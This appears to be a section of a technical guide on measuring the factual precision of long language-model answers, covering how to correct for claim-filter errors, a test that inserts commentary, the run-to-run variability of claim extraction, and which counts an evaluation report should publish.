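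Error rates alone are not enough for this correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate two rates from a sample that both people and a judge model have labeled. For a claim filter, sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of claims that it keeps, and specificity $q_0$ is the share of commentary that it removes. If $r$ is the share of all statements that the filter keeps, the true share of claims is

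$$\theta = \frac{r + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

In the example, $r$ is 0.74 and both rates are 0.9, so $\theta$ is 0.80. The formula recovers the 80 claims, but it gives the same answer whether or not the eight lost claims were supported.

The same formula can correct a verifier's labels, with $\theta$ as the share of claims that people would mark supported. It becomes unreliable when its denominator, $q_1 + q_0 - 1$, is small. If the denominator is 0.1, a one-point error in $r$ becomes a ten-point error in $\theta$. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this instability and about using one set of error rates for several models without justification. A filter may classify one model's plain sentences correctly but misclassify another's citation markers, so comparing two models requires a labeled sample from each.

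The sample needs enough commentary to estimate specificity precisely. If a fifth of the statements are commentary, a random sample of 100 statements contains about 20 pieces of commentary, and an estimated specificity of 90% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. With 100 pieces of commentary, the standard error is 3 points. Taking at most one statement from each answer, as in the VeriScore audit, prevents a few unusual answers from dominating the result.

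Between audits, a rise in the number of statements the verifier labels "unverifiable" probably means the extractor is letting more non-claims through. FaStfact's verifier can give this label to a statement that is ambiguous, a question or an opinion, and Wan and colleagues leave such statements out of the score. To detect lost claims, Huang and colleagues use the share of answers from which an extractor returns nothing. This is only a rough sign, because some answers contain no claims and an extractor can miss most of an answer's claims but still return a few.

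### Inserting known commentary

Evaluators can also add commentary to answers they have already graded, then grade them again. The added text says nothing about the subject, so any change beyond normal variation is an error. Ramprasad and Wallace's experiment with empty phrases tested only graders that score whole summaries, so the following version for claim-by-claim graders is a proposal:

1. Choose about 100 graded answers with a range of scores.
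2. Make a copy of each and add the product's usual greeting, preface or disclaimer. Put it at the start of some answers and at the end of others, and in some join it to a claim, as in "As an AI model I can make mistakes, but the tower was completed in 1889."
3. Make another copy of each and add a claim about the subject, true in half the copies and false in the rest.
4. Grade the originals and all the copies in the same session.
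5. Find the added text in the list of extracted statements and record the verdict on each statement that came from it.

Checking the list matters because the score can stay the same when the filter fails. Suppose six of an answer's ten claims are supported, and the commentary produces five more statements. If the verifier marks three of those five as supported, the score is 9 of 15, which is still 60%. The list would show that the filter had missed all five.

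The copies with added claims test whether the filter makes the opposite mistake of dropping claims it should keep. If it keeps the true claims and drops the false ones, it will raise scores by hiding errors. The false claims should resemble mistakes the model makes, since absurd ones may be easier to recognise.

Ramprasad and Wallace also compared the effect of correcting a factual error with the effect of harmless edits such as paraphrasing, and some graders' scores changed more after the harmless edits. In another experiment, the researchers appended a random sentence from the source document to summaries that contained an error. On most graders, this raised the score far more than it should have, often by as much as correcting the error would. To judge the size of a disclaimer's effect, an evaluator can similarly correct one known error in each answer and compare the resulting score change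 with the change from adding a disclaimer.

The insertion test takes little work because nobody has to label the added text. However, it covers only the phrases that the evaluator thought to add. A filter will probably do better on phrases that appear as examples in its prompt, so the evaluator should include some that don't. The test also can't show how much commentary real answers contain, so the hand-labeled sample is still needed.

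### Repeating the extraction

A grader can give different results for the same answer. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two scoring runs produced identical claim lists for fewer than half of the answers. Lists that differ by a single claim are not identical, so this doesn't show how much the scores changed.

*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a better idea of the size of the differences, although it covers models' written reasoning, not chat answers. The researchers extracted claims from the same text three times and measured the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of claims two lists share divided by the number of distinct claims in both. It averaged 0.89 for text from Kimi-K2 Thinking and 0.79 for text from DeepSeek V3.2. With two lists of 25 claims, an overlap of 0.79 means about 22 match. The researchers counted only exact matches, so some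 of the differences may be only in wording.

Small differences in the lists can still affect a comparison between models. The study of factuality methods also scored one model's answers to 64 prompts twice with SAFE's F1@100, and the results differed by 1.51 points, with a confidence interval from −2.05 to 5.04. In an early test, a model trained with the FactAlign method had scored 2.72 points higher than the original model, but repeating the evaluation of a single model could plausibly produce a gap that large. The researchers then scored both models together on the same 190 prompts and found a gain of 2.68 points, with an interval from 1.28 to 4.15, which is good evidence that the gain was real.

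An evaluator can test a filter by extracting claims once and scoring the same list with and without the filter. Repeating the whole process several times shows how much the difference in scores varies. Averaging the runs reduces random variation but not consistent mistakes, such as always removing hedged claims.

### What to publish

A precision score is hard to interpret without the counts used to calculate it. The table shows what a report could include, assuming that the 100 statements in the example came from ten answers, the model declined two other questions, and all eight lost claims were unsupported.

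| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Score without the filter | 80% (80 of 100) |
| Score with the filter | 84% (62 of 74) |
| Score corrected with hand labels | 75% (60 of 80) |
| Statements per answer, before and after filtering | 10.0 and 7.4 |
| Share of statements removed | 26% |
| Filter errors | 10% of claims removed, 10% of commentary kept |
| Refusal rate | 2 of 12 questions (17%) |
| Answers with no claims that were not refusals | 0 of 10 |

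The scores before and after filtering show how much the result depends on the filter, and the corrected score shows whether the filter helped. The report should give the share of claims removed for each model, so that readers can spot a filter that works better on one model's style than another's. If hand labeling is too expensive to repeat for every evaluation, the report should also give the date and size of the last labeled sample.

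*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* also recommends publishing claim counts and refusal rates alongside scores that account for relevance. The report should explain how the evaluator identified refusals. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found keyword searches unreliable for this and used GPT-4 Turbo instead.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* advises stating whether a confidence interval covers variation in the test questions, the hand-labeled sample, repeated grader runs or some combination. When two models have nearly the same score, even a small remaining bias can rank the worse one higher.

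Publishing the filter's full prompt lets other people repeat the evaluation and see what counted as a claim. Zhang and colleagues publish theirs, which includes rules for stray citation markup. Under those rules, a sentence that begins with markup is never a claim, but a claim in the model's own words still counts if markup follows it. The report should also give the exact versions of the extractor and verifier models, because a provider can change a model without changing its name.

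The report should also state the evidence source and the version of the question set. In the study of factuality methods, checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers, and changed the ranking. Using LongFact questions regenerated in 2026 instead of the 2024 version shifted absolute scores by about 19 points for the same model.
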